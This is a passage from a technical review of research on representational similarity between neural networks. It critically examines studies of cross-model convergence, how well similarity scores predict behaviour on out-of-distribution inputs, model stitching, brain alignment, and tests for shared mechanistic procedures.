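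Anyone who finds a low score on unfamiliar inputs can run the same check by adding some of those inputs to the fit and scoring the rest. Kolling and colleagues' measure needs no fitted map, and their distorted images still scored lower than the untouched ones, so at least some of the disagreement on unusual images is not an artifact of fitting.

### Choosing images that raise vision-language alignment

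When vision models agree on an image, vision and language models tend to agree on it too. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, used the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions from Huh and colleagues' study. They took four large, differently trained vision transformers, centred their representations, scaled each model's whole set to the same size, and rotated the sets into a shared space. An image's dispersion is the average distance between the models' rotated representations of it and the consensus, so low dispersion means high agreement.

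They then selected sets of images with low, high or random dispersion and compared each vision model with language models that had read the captions. They measured similarity with a version of CKA that counts only each input's ten nearest neighbours. Vision-language similarity was higher on low-dispersion images, up to about twice as high for some pairings. The result was the same when they selected images by the main pattern of variation in the distances instead of the average distance.

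In another test, they removed a quarter of the images and recomputed the similarity on the remaining 768. Removing the most dispersed images raised the similarity for every pairing with 12 language models, and removing the least dispersed lowered it. The increase could partly reflect the smaller set, but set size can't explain why the similarity differed between the two sets of 768.

The choice of images can thus change how well supported the Platonic hypothesis appears, much as the Re-Align competitors could lower CKA by selecting images. Low-dispersion images are not necessarily better evidence, because if they are mostly simple pictures with obvious captions, high agreement on them may not extend to harder images. Hosseini and colleagues do not establish which features make an image low in dispersion.

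Dispersion is an imperfect measure of disagreement for two reasons. First, Hosseini and colleagues fitted the shared space on the same images they scored, and with 1,024 images in 1,536 dimensions, rotations can bring even unrelated representations fairly close together. Second, dispersion depends on the length of the vectors. If two models' vectors for an image both have length $\ell$ and are separated by an angle $\theta$, each lies $\ell\sin(\theta/2)$ from their midpoint, so doubling the length doubles the dispersion even though the angle is the same. An image near the centre of every model's space can therefore have low dispersion even if its vectors point in quite different directions.

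A leave-one-out check suggests that dispersion is partly a property of the image. Dispersion among three of the vision models predicted the fourth's distance from their consensus, with modest correlations of 0.21 to 0.43. The highest was for CLIP, whose fine-tuned copy was among the other three. An image's distance from the centre could also produce some of the correlation, if the same images tend to be far from the centre in every model.

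Saha and colleagues also used 800 captioned images to fit rotations that map vision and language models into one space. Among 200 new pairs, the image nearest a caption was the correct one 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for CLIP, which was trained for this task. When matching images to captions, the shared space was correct 41.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for CLIP. Finding one match among 200 is a fairly coarse test, and the new pairs came from the same collection as the fitting pairs, so the result doesn't conflict with neighbour overlap collapsing in very large sets.

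### Predicting disagreement from one model

One model's representation of an image can partly predict whether other models will represent it differently. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, named this disagreement after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses describe the same event differently. They compared the image's neighbours in each model, so they did not need to map the representations into a shared space. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023) had already compared neighbours to judge whether a model's representation of an input was reliable.

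For each image, the researchers found the 50 nearest images in ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million, separately in the representations of CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer. The agreement score is the share of CLIP's 50 neighbours that also appear in another model's list, averaged over the other two models. They then trained a small network to predict this score from CLIP's representation alone.

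On 100,000 test images, predicted and measured agreement had a correlation of 0.737. When each of the other two models replaced CLIP, the correlations were 0.746 and 0.708. The predictions therefore account for roughly half of the variation in agreement. CLIP's neighbours help determine the agreement score, which could make the score easier to predict from CLIP, so Ma and colleagues also used CLIP to predict agreement among three other models. The correlation fell to 0.578, which means the predictions account for a third of the variation, but CLIP's representation still contained information about disagreements among other models.

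The small network may work partly by recognising the category. If models usually agree about envelopes and disagree about birds in flight, it can predict disagreement just by telling envelopes from birds. Gabriel and colleagues had the same problem in a different task. An input's position in their shared space seemed to predict whether one language model would answer a question correctly, but the model had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly. Within the factual questions, they found no significant signal. Computing Ma and colleagues' correlation separately within each category would show how much of their result comes from differences between categories.

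They also applied the CLIP-based predictor to other images without retraining it.

| Images | Correlation between predicted and measured agreement |
|---|---|
| New photographs collected to resemble ImageNet | 0.71–0.72 |
| Aircraft | 0.66 |
| Paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet categories | 0.51 |
| Car models | 0.43 |
| Satellite images | 0.41 |
| ImageNet with mild noise | 0.73 |
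| ImageNet with the heaviest noise | 0.39 |

The predictor is thus least reliable on some of the least familiar images, where a warning would be most useful. Some of the drop in correlation could occur because the models disagree about nearly all satellite images, which would leave little variation to predict and keep the correlation low even if every prediction were close.

Comparing neighbours avoids the need for a fitted map, but it still depends on familiar data. The reference images always came from ImageNet, so the score for a satellite image measures whether the models agree on which ordinary photographs it resembles. Two models could disagree on this even if they grouped satellite images of forests and towns in exactly the same way. A reference set of satellite images would test the grouping directly.

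### Concepts the models never learned

In a small study, *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, on concepts that people recognise easily but that are not ImageNet categories. They used 100 images for each of five concepts: cats, dogs, cars, microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian art form of geometric and floral patterns.

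For each concept, they averaged the activations in the layer before the output and scaled the average to sum to one. They scaled each image's activations the same way and measured its KL divergence from the concept's average. In both networks, the divergence was much higher for rangoli and microscope images than for images of cats, dogs and cars, so the unfamiliar concepts had less consistent representations.

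The labels were also scattered. ResNet-50's most common label covered only 22% of rangoli images and 15% of microscope images, and MobileNetV2's covered 14% and 12%. The top five labels covered 37–63% of the images of these concepts, compared with 89–99% for the familiar ones. But Ponde and colleagues merged cat and dog breeds and car types into broader groups, which makes the labels for familiar concepts look more concentrated.

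These numbers measure consistency within each network. Both networks could still scatter the rangoli images in exactly the same way, which would make their representations perfectly similar. One could check this by comparing the two networks' neighbours or labels for each image. With only two networks and 100 images per concept, the study also can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of variety, since rangoli patterns may look less alike than cats do. Ponde and colleagues call their findings indicative rather than conclusive.

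### Inputs built to split models

Several years before these measures appeared, *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed generating images that two models classify differently and showing them to people. Because the models disagree, at least one must fail to predict a person's answer. The search needs no correct labels, since it only has to make the models disagree. Ordinary adversarial examples, by contrast, may fool both models in the same way.

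The opposite approach uses model metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, took a natural image or sound and generated a different input with matching activations at a chosen layer, so that layer represents both inputs the same way. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people recognised them at close to chance. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs, narrowed this gap between models and people the most but did not close it.

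*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes searching for an image that matches several models at once by switching between them every few steps. This can produce recognisable images even for late layers. The paper's explanation is that each model ignores some differences that the others don't, so an image that has to match all of them keeps more of what matters for the task. If this is right, a noise-like metamer of one model is a good candidate for an input that other models would represent differently.

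Such images are far from anything in the training data, and models might differ on them but agree on every realistic input. In *Let's disagree to agree*, Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024) tested both artificial and natural images. They first drew squares at random distances apart, because convolutional layers process small regions while attention layers can connect distant ones. On these drawings, CKA separated 100 convolutional models from 100 attention models much more clearly than it did on ImageNet.

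They then looked for natural images that divide 1,355 vision models, comparing the models' labels instead of their representations. An image's agreement is the share of model pairs that give it the same label. If six of ten models answer "dog" and four answer "wolf", 21 of the 45 pairs agree and the score is 0.47. Models that label an image correctly agree with each other, so the minimum possible agreement rises with accuracy. Even so, some images in ObjectNet divided the models at every level of accuracy.

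## Whether similar representations predict similar behaviour

If two models have the same last-layer representations and turn them into answers in the same way, they give the same answers. But real models are only partly alike, and their similarity scores usually come from in-distribution inputs. The proofs described earlier show that models can be similar in their representations or their outputs without being similar in both, so it takes experiments to find out how well such a score predicts whether two models will behave alike on out-of-distribution inputs.

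The result also depends on how behaviour is measured. Many studies compare accuracy, which is a crude measure. Two classifiers that each label 80% of images correctly could be wrong about the same images or about entirely different ones. In the second case, they give different answers for 40% of the images. Agreement, the share of inputs that both models label the same way, captures this difference and can be measured without knowing the correct labels.

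### From familiar sentences to unfamiliar ones

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether representations of familiar inputs predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones. They used 100 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned with different random seeds on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence implies another. The copies performed about equally well on MNLI. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on one part of HANS, a set of sentence pairs that can't be judged correctly just by looking for shared words.

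Ding and colleagues took the copy with the highest HANS accuracy as a reference. They used only MNLI sentences to measure how far every other copy's representations were from the reference's, then checked whether the more distant copies had larger accuracy gaps on HANS. They repeated the test with other models and other unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over layers.

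| Models | Unfamiliar inputs | Procrustes | CKA | A version of CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BERT copies, different fine-tuning seeds | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 100 smaller BERT models, different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 smaller models | Sentences with numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 small image classifiers, different training seeds | Distorted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

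The HANS result shows that representations of familiar sentences can contain information about behaviour on unfamiliar ones, but the other results show that they don't do so reliably. For numerical reasoning, the correlations at most layers were indistinguishable from chance. Ding and colleagues suggest that this may be because accuracy varied less in these tests than on HANS, or because two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one. The second explanation can't account for the image classifier results, because those models had only one source of randomness.

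Even the HANS result is not a usable forecast, because choosing the reference copy required the correct HANS labels.

CKA may do poorly here because it is insensitive to directions with little variance. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, lowest-variance first. They had to delete 97% of them before CKA showed a larger change than the usual difference between two random seeds. By then, the accuracy of a linear sentiment classifier using the representations had fallen from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance passed the same threshold earlier, with about 85% of directions deleted and 70% accuracy.

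### Accuracy gaps on the same images

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues also correlated the representational similarity of each pair of models, measured by CKA, with the difference between their accuracies on each of 23 image datasets. The correlation was strongly negative on datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers or pets, so models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy. The one exception was SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

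The relationship was much less regular on datasets with many kinds of objects, and it was weakest on ImageNet-1k, where many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. It was also consistently weak on specialised images, such as tissue slides. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models can classify varied photographs with informative backgrounds well using several strategies, while telling flowers apart requires a narrower set of features. They add that some of the models were trained on ImageNet and could have learned features that work only on that dataset.

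Part of the strong correlation on flowers may arise simply because weak models differ from strong ones in both accuracy and representation. That would produce a correlation even if CKA can't predict anything about two strong models. But no pair of models on these datasets was both accurate and dissimilar, which suggests that high accuracy there does require similar representations.

Each comparison measured similarity and accuracy on the same dataset, so these results don't test whether similarity predicts behaviour on new inputs. They still cast doubt on using ImageNet similarity to make such predictions, because CKA on ImageNet was a poor predictor of accuracy gaps even on ImageNet.

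### Which measures follow behaviour

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets, including silhouettes, restyled ImageNet images, and images for new tasks such as recognising flowers. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on each model's representations, then compared the classifiers' answers in about ten ways, such as whether two models were wrong about the same images or confused the same categories.

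Bo and colleagues correlated the models' representational similarity with their behavioural similarity on each dataset. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for CCA. They conclude that measures that preserve the overall geometry agree best with behaviour. Linear regression is so flexible that the activations of trained networks could be used to predict those of untrained ones well.

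The 19 models included untrained networks, however, and these could account for much of the correlation. An untrained network behaves very differently from a trained one, so any measure that separates the two groups will appear to follow behaviour. Suppose pairs that mix a trained and an untrained network differ from the other pairs by $g_1$ standard deviations in representational similarity and by $g_2$ in behavioural similarity, and that the two kinds of similarity are otherwise unrelated. The correlation across all pairs is then

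$$r=\frac{q\,g_1g_2}{\sqrt{(1+q\,g_1^2)(1+q\,g_2^2)}},$$

where $q$ is the share of mixed pairs multiplied by the share of the rest. If four of the 19 networks were untrained, 60 of the 171 pairs would be mixed and $q$ would be about 0.23. Bo and colleagues report a separation of 3.73 for Procrustes distance and 1.68 for the behavioural measure that separated the groups least. These values alone give a correlation of about 0.55, and a larger behavioural separation would raise it further. For CCA, with a separation of 0.57, the same calculation gives 0.16.

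This is a rough estimate, but it reproduces much of the difference between the measures. The study therefore supports using Procrustes distance or CKA to detect large differences in behaviour. Someone choosing between two well-trained models would need the same correlations calculated without the untrained networks. Like the previous study, this one measured similarity and behaviour on the same dataset, so a high correlation on silhouettes doesn't mean that similarity on ordinary photographs predicts behaviour on silhouettes.

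### Most alike on the problems they fail

Language models' representations can be more similar on problems the models get wrong than on problems they get right. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus two with about 70 billion, on 800 problems, with 200 each from GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (commonsense). They recorded the activations in every layer at the last token of the prompt. They classed a problem as hard if at most four of the 14 smaller models solved it and as easy if at least ten did.

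| Comparison | CKA on hard problems | CKA on easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 14 models, all problems | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| Models with about 70 billion parameters, all problems | 0.901 | 0.839 |
| Four models without instruction tuning (solved by none or by all four) | 0.962 | 0.827 |
| 14 models, mathematics only | 0.76 | 0.89 |

CKA was higher on hard problems in three of the four domains, by 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for commonsense, but lower in mathematics. The commonsense difference is negligible, so the effect is clear only in science and misconceptions.

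Sample size doesn't explain the main result. There were 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, so the chance level of CKA was nearly the same for both. In the test with four models, the easy set was smaller, which would have raised its score. The mix of domains could matter more. CKA depends on the categories in the probe set, and hard and easy problems may come from the four sources in different proportions. The separate results for science and misconceptions avoid that problem.

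Usama and Chang believe this contradicts the Platonic hypothesis, which they take to predict that models are most similar on the inputs where they succeed. That seems too strong, because Huh and colleagues compared stronger models with weaker ones on the same inputs, and their hypothesis doesn't clearly imply which inputs a given pair of models will represent most alike.

The results show that a high score doesn't indicate that two models will give the same answer. Usama and Chang split the problems by whether a pair of models had given the same answer. CKA was 0.951 on problems where the answers differed and 0.906 where they matched, and it was higher for differing answers in 83 of the 91 pairs. Differences in subset size may account for some of the gap. The study doesn't report whether pairs with higher overall CKA agree more often, which someone would need to know to predict behaviour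 from a score.

*Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) also links high CKA with failure, although it compares layers within a single network instead of comparing two models. One network estimated properties of the universe from simulated maps of gas temperature. It failed on maps from a different simulation, and its layers were more similar to one another on those maps. A second network, which used maps of matter and still worked when the simulation changed, showed no such increase.

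### Explanations for the inversion

Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard prompt, so that each model ends up with a similar average of the whole text. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of magnitude 0.41 to 0.48. They measured diffuseness by entropy, which also rises with prompt length. Perfectly even attention has an entropy of 3.9 over 50 tokens and 5.3 over 200. If harder problems tend to be longer, length could produce some of the correlation. The researchers also did not alter the attention patterns to test whether similarity would change.

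Their explanation for the mathematics result is that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this after seeing the result and acknowledge that it needs independent validation. If it is right, formal logic should show the same reversal.

### What the last token of a prompt can show

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode inputs similarly but differ in how they produce outputs.

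However, all the activations come from the end of the prompt, so the comparison between earlier and later layers doesn't cover the generation of an answer, which can take many tokens for a mathematics problem. The last layers at that position prepare the first token of the reply. Two models could differ there because one tends to begin with "The" and the other with "Let's", even if they go on to solve the problem in the same way. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

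CKA in the embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token, was 0.000, probably also because of the choice of position. If every prompt ended with the same token, the layer would produce the same vector for all 800 problems, and centring would reduce those vectors to zero, leaving nothing to compare. Usama and Chang attribute the score to the models' different vocabularies, but that would leave it at its chance level, which is above zero.

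Their most surprising finding is that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones. CKA across all 800 problems was 0.864 for networks with random weights and 0.612 for trained models, and neighbour overlap was 0.592 and 0.435 respectively. They infer that models start out similar and training makes them less so. But a random transformer still mixes the tokens of its prompt, so prompts with similar wording or length probably get similar vectors in any such network. This would raise scores much as pixel similarity does for images. Trained models could depart from this surface similarity in partly different ways and still represent the meaning of the problems more similarly than untrained networks do. Because untrained networks score 0.864, a raw CKA of 0.8 with this method is weak evidence that models have learned similar representations.

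In their last experiment, Usama and Chang tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict one model's success from its representations also predicted other models' success with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that this classifier relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed. This was about one answer, since the test covered only the five problems that all 14 models solved, or at most 70 answers. In a larger test, 5.5% changed.

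The shared representations may still contribute to the answers despite the low figure. A classifier can predict success by detecting that a problem is of a difficult type, which is information a model doesn't need to solve it. None of these experiments compares the steps two models take to reach an answer, so they don't show that the models reason differently.

### Agreement between outputs

Outputs sometimes carry over to new inputs more regularly than representations do. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on familiar and on shifted data. Earlier work had shown that models' accuracies on the two kinds of data often fall on a straight line after a standard transformation. Baek and colleagues found that agreement does too:

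$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{OOD}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{ID}})+b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, $a$ was 0.870 and $b$ was −0.239. Two networks that agree on 95% of ordinary images should therefore agree on about 88% of foggy ones, and two that agree on 90% should agree on about 81%.

The line relating agreement between models on familiar and new data explained more than 97% of the variation in agreement on six of the eight shifts in the main comparison, including satellite images from other times and places. Its slope and intercept were close to those for accuracy, so one can estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels by fitting the line to agreement between models and applying it to the model's accuracy on familiar data. Where the pattern held, the average error of these estimates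 was at most two percentage points.

The equivalent figure for similarity scores in the study of 64 vision models was 57%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because most of Baek and colleagues' shifts kept the same categories. Accuracy also explains some of the regularity in agreement, since two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs. But the lines also matched for pairs of inaccurate models, so accuracy can't explain all of it.

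The pattern did not hold on the other two shifts. The line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, and 42% on wildlife camera photographs. Baek and colleagues found that accuracy didn't follow a line on these datasets either, and proposed that accuracy follows a line exactly when agreement does. But *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that disagreement followed a line on Camelyon17 even though error rates did not. Its explanation is that a shift can change which label is correct for an input, which affects accuracy but not whether two models agree. The two papers may have reached different results because they studied different kinds of models.

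### Shared starting points and shared mistakes

Models that start from the same pretrained network can agree too often on unfamiliar data for their agreement to predict their accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this with several large pretrained models. In one experiment, the researchers froze CLIP and trained only a final linear layer. Classifiers that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples agreed almost as often on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, even though accuracy fell. Agreement followed the same linear trend as accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar images only when the final layers started from different random weights. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy estimates based on agreement were off by 37% on average when only the order of the examples varied, compared with 15% when the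 starting weights varied.

All the classifiers in this experiment used the same frozen representations, so CKA between them is 1 on any probe set, familiar or not. How often they agreed on unfamiliar images still depended on the starting weights of the final layer. So even a perfect similarity score on the new inputs doesn't determine how similar two models' answers will be.

Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten methods of predicting accuracy ranked models from most to least accurate on 29 shifted datasets. The agreement method had a rank correlation of 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of ImageNet's test set, and 0.973 on ObjectNet. The correlation was −0.637 on Camelyon17 and −0.530 on a subgroup of patients in a set of chest X-rays, so on these two the method tended to rank less accurate models above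 more accurate ones.

Yu and colleagues attribute many of the failures, including the one on X-rays, to spurious correlations in the training data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, and classifiers learn to label blond men confidently as not blond. Two classifiers that have learned this shortcut agree about blond men, but both are wrong. When the researchers tested each category of another dataset separately, where no such correlation was present, the agreement method worked well.

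One missing experiment would measure both CKA and agreement on familiar inputs, then check whether the two together predict agreement on unfamiliar inputs better than agreement on familiar inputs alone. If they don't, someone who can observe both models' outputs would have no reason to compare their representations to predict this agreement.

### Joining two models together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. The front part of model A, up to a chosen layer, feeds a small trainable layer $S$, called the stitch, which feeds the back part of model B:

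$$f(x)=B_{\text{back}}\big(S(A_{\text{front}}(x))\big).$$

Researchers keep both models fixed and train only the stitch, usually to get the right answers on the task. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as B, they count the two representations as compatible. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) credits the method to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) and presents it as an alternative to scores such as CKA that don't directly measure what a network does.

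Two models can be stitched together successfully without capturing similar information, although a working stitch is often taken as evidence that they do. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* by successfully stitching together models with very different biases, and even models trained on different tasks and different types of data. They also stitched clusters of random noise into networks trained on handwritten digits or on ImageNet.

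For example, suppose every 0 in a set of digit images is red and every 1 is blue, and that model A recognises only colour and model B only shape. The stitch can learn to map A's red cluster to where B represents 0s and A's blue cluster to where B represents 1s. B's remaining layers then give the right answers, although A has no information about shape. Random noise in place of A's representations would work equally well if it formed one cluster for each digit. On new images with shuffled colours, the combined network would classify by colour, while B would classify by shape.

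*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives an upper limit on the error of a stitched network from the alignment between the two models' Gram matrices. Close alignment can therefore guarantee low stitching error. This doesn't conflict with the noise result, because the limit doesn't imply that models with low stitching error are closely aligned.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the misleading results to ordinary stitching not accounting for which input changes each model is insensitive to. Training the stitch only to produce the right answers is too lenient, according to the paper, because the stitch can exploit quirks in how B reaches its decisions. Training it to reproduce B's activations at the join is too strict, because it penalises differences that B's later layers would filter out. As a compromise, the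 paper proposes training the combined network to reproduce B's activations in every layer from the join to the one before the output.

In the colour example, this stricter test would reveal model A's reliance on colour if B's later layers still distinguished one handwritten zero from another, since colour alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The test would not reveal this if B's later layers represented all zeros the same way. Testing the combined network on digits with shuffled colours would reveal it in either case.

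## What a similarity score can show about shared understanding

A high similarity score shows that two models share an understanding only if four conditions hold. The score must reflect a structure that both models give the probe inputs, and that structure must also hold on new inputs. Both models must use it in the same way to produce their outputs, and this shared use must amount to understanding. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

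### Where the inference can fail

Even on the probe set, a high score may come mostly from chance or from a few strong directions in the activations. When Koepke and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Inferring that two models are similar on the probe set is still the easiest step to defend, because a researcher already has everything needed to check it. They can calibrate the score against chance, compute other measures from the same activations, and test whether the models agree on which inputs are close neighbours in a large set.

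Extending the result to new inputs is riskier, because training may never have determined how the models represent them. Braun and colleagues proved that some linear networks must match perfectly on their training inputs but can differ on any others. The best argument for extending the result is that relative similarity often carries over, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets in Ciernik and colleagues' study. Researchers can also measure similarity directly on the new inputs, without labels, but this extends the claim only to the kinds of input tested.

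Two models can also have the same representations and use them differently. Classifiers built on the same frozen CLIP representations classified unfamiliar images differently when their final layers started from different weights. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden representations from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on the type of solution each network had learned, such as whether its representations were specific to the task, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

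*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) offers the best theoretical defence of inferring shared use from shared structure. It treats representational similarity as similarity on one very demanding task, reconstructing the input. Models that match on this task also match on every task whose answer the input determines. But this guarantee covers only the information that could be extracted from the representations, and a model may leave much of it unused. An ordinary similarity score also doesn't establish that two models match on reconstruction.

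Finally, two models can use the same structure in the same way and both be wrong. In Yu and colleagues' example of celebrity photographs, classifiers had learned the same shortcut, so they agreed that blond men were not blond. One could reply that understanding is just using information in a certain way, so moving from shared use to shared understanding needs no further evidence. Whether that reply works depends on what "shared understanding" means.

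### Three senses of shared understanding

In the weakest sense, two models share an understanding if they contain the same information in a similarly accessible form. It would be evidence of this if a simple rule fitted on one model could also extract the information correctly from the other, on inputs that were not used to fit it.

A stronger sense of shared understanding requires the models to reach their answers by the same procedure. To show this, researchers would have to change the same intermediate quantity in both models and check that the outputs change in the same way.

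In a third sense, the models share a concept if they apply it to the same cases, including cases where the usual clues conflict. To claim that both models understand the concept correctly, researchers also have to compare the models' answers with the facts or with people's judgements.

Smith and colleagues describe two models that identify birds, one by shape and the other by plumage, and count them as different because they rely on different information. The models clearly follow different procedures, but each might still contain some information about the feature it doesn't use. They might even apply the same names to the same birds, so the third sense doesn't require the second.

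A similarity score is most relevant to the first sense of shared understanding. It provides little evidence about procedure, and it can support a claim about concepts only if the probe set includes cases where the clues conflict.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Evidence of shared information often comes from a fitted map, but the wrong model can fit best when the map is flexible. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models and about 4.5 million human judgements. For each judgement, a person saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out.

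Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation to each model's representations so that the model predicted these choices as well as possible. They then used one fitted model to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as people show. They refitted all 20 models from scratch to these artificial choices, including the model that generated them. If predictive accuracy identifies the right representation, the generating model should predict them best.

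With a few thousand training trials, the model that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The figure stayed below 50% with 100,000 trials and below 80% with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, with one version of CLIP often ranking first when another model had generated the data.

A fitted transformation can undo any invertible linear change to a model's representations, just as a network's next layer can. Two models that differ only by such a change therefore make the same predictions after fitting, even if the CKA between them is low. Real models also differ in other ways, but Avitan and Golan found that the models whose geometry changed most during fitting were harder to identify as the source of their own data.

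Reducing every model to 500 features, to give them all the same number of adjustable weights, didn't help. Restricting the transformation made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices. Accuracy was only 73.7% even on the easier task of identifying whether the generating model was supervised, self-supervised or trained on captions.

The exact percentages depend on the 20 models and on this task. The test was also easier than a real study of human vision, because the true source was always among the candidates, and a real study can't include the human visual system as one. Avitan and Golan tested the models on new photographs from the same collection. They suggest that out-of-distribution images, or images chosen to make the models disagree, might distinguish the candidates better, but they did not test this.

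### Comparing patterns of relations

A single score can also hide differences that appear when researchers compare a representation with several others. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people who watched short videos. For most visual regions of the brain, several very different models scored about as well as the best one.

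They then compared each model layer with all the visual regions, which gave each layer a list of scores called an alignment pattern. To get a reference pattern for a region, they compared one person's activity in that region with another person's activity in every region. These reference patterns were highly consistent across people.

Suppose the reference pattern for an early visual region is 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 across an early, a middle and a late region. One model scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and another scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Both score 0.8 on the early region, but the first model's pattern correlates with the reference at over 0.99 and the second's at 0.43.

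In the real data, models with equivalent scores on one region often had different patterns, and none matched the reference as well as people's brains matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall scores but matched the patterns of most regions poorly. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can predict brain activity well without being a good model of how the brain works.

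However, their measure is a correlation, so it ignores the size of the differences between regions' scores. They argue that a good model of an early visual region should not predict later regions equally well. Yet a model that scores 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 in the example predicts all three almost equally well and also correlates with the reference at over 0.99. Comparing the sizes of the differences as well would fix this.

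The same approach could compare two neural networks. A researcher would score one layer of model A against every layer of model B, then check whether a retrained copy of B gives the same pattern of scores. This is a stricter test than reporting the best match between layers, but the result would still apply only to the inputs used.

### Testing for the same procedure

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network computes its answers, usually by finding the components responsible (a circuit) and describing the procedure they carry out. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks follow the same procedure, without first describing that procedure. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

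Their test creates variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a variant of network 1 has representations closer to another variant of network 1 than to a variant of network 2, and does the same starting from network 2. If the two networks follow the same procedure, each check should come out either way about equally often. With $c$ as the average number of checks, out of two, in which a variant is closer to its own kind, the score is

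$$\text{congruity}=1-|c-1|.$$

It is 1 when the variants are indistinguishable ($c=1$) and 0 when they are always closer to their own kind ($c=2$).

To check the method, Sun and Toneva hand-coded six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sorted the list and two used counting. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method distinguished networks that had almost the same outputs.

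They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, and variants were closer to their own family in roughly 94% of checks.

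This second result is harder to interpret because the two circuits belong to different model families. Differences in training data or design could lower congruity even if both families followed the same procedure. Although the method doesn't require a description of the procedure, someone must still find the circuit to know which components matter. The researchers took this information from the earlier circuit studies.

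The theory behind the method also shows when similar representations are weak evidence of a shared procedure. Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the distance between two networks' representations and $d_{\text{interp}}$ the distance between their explanations. Sun and Toneva prove that, under certain assumptions,

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms},$$

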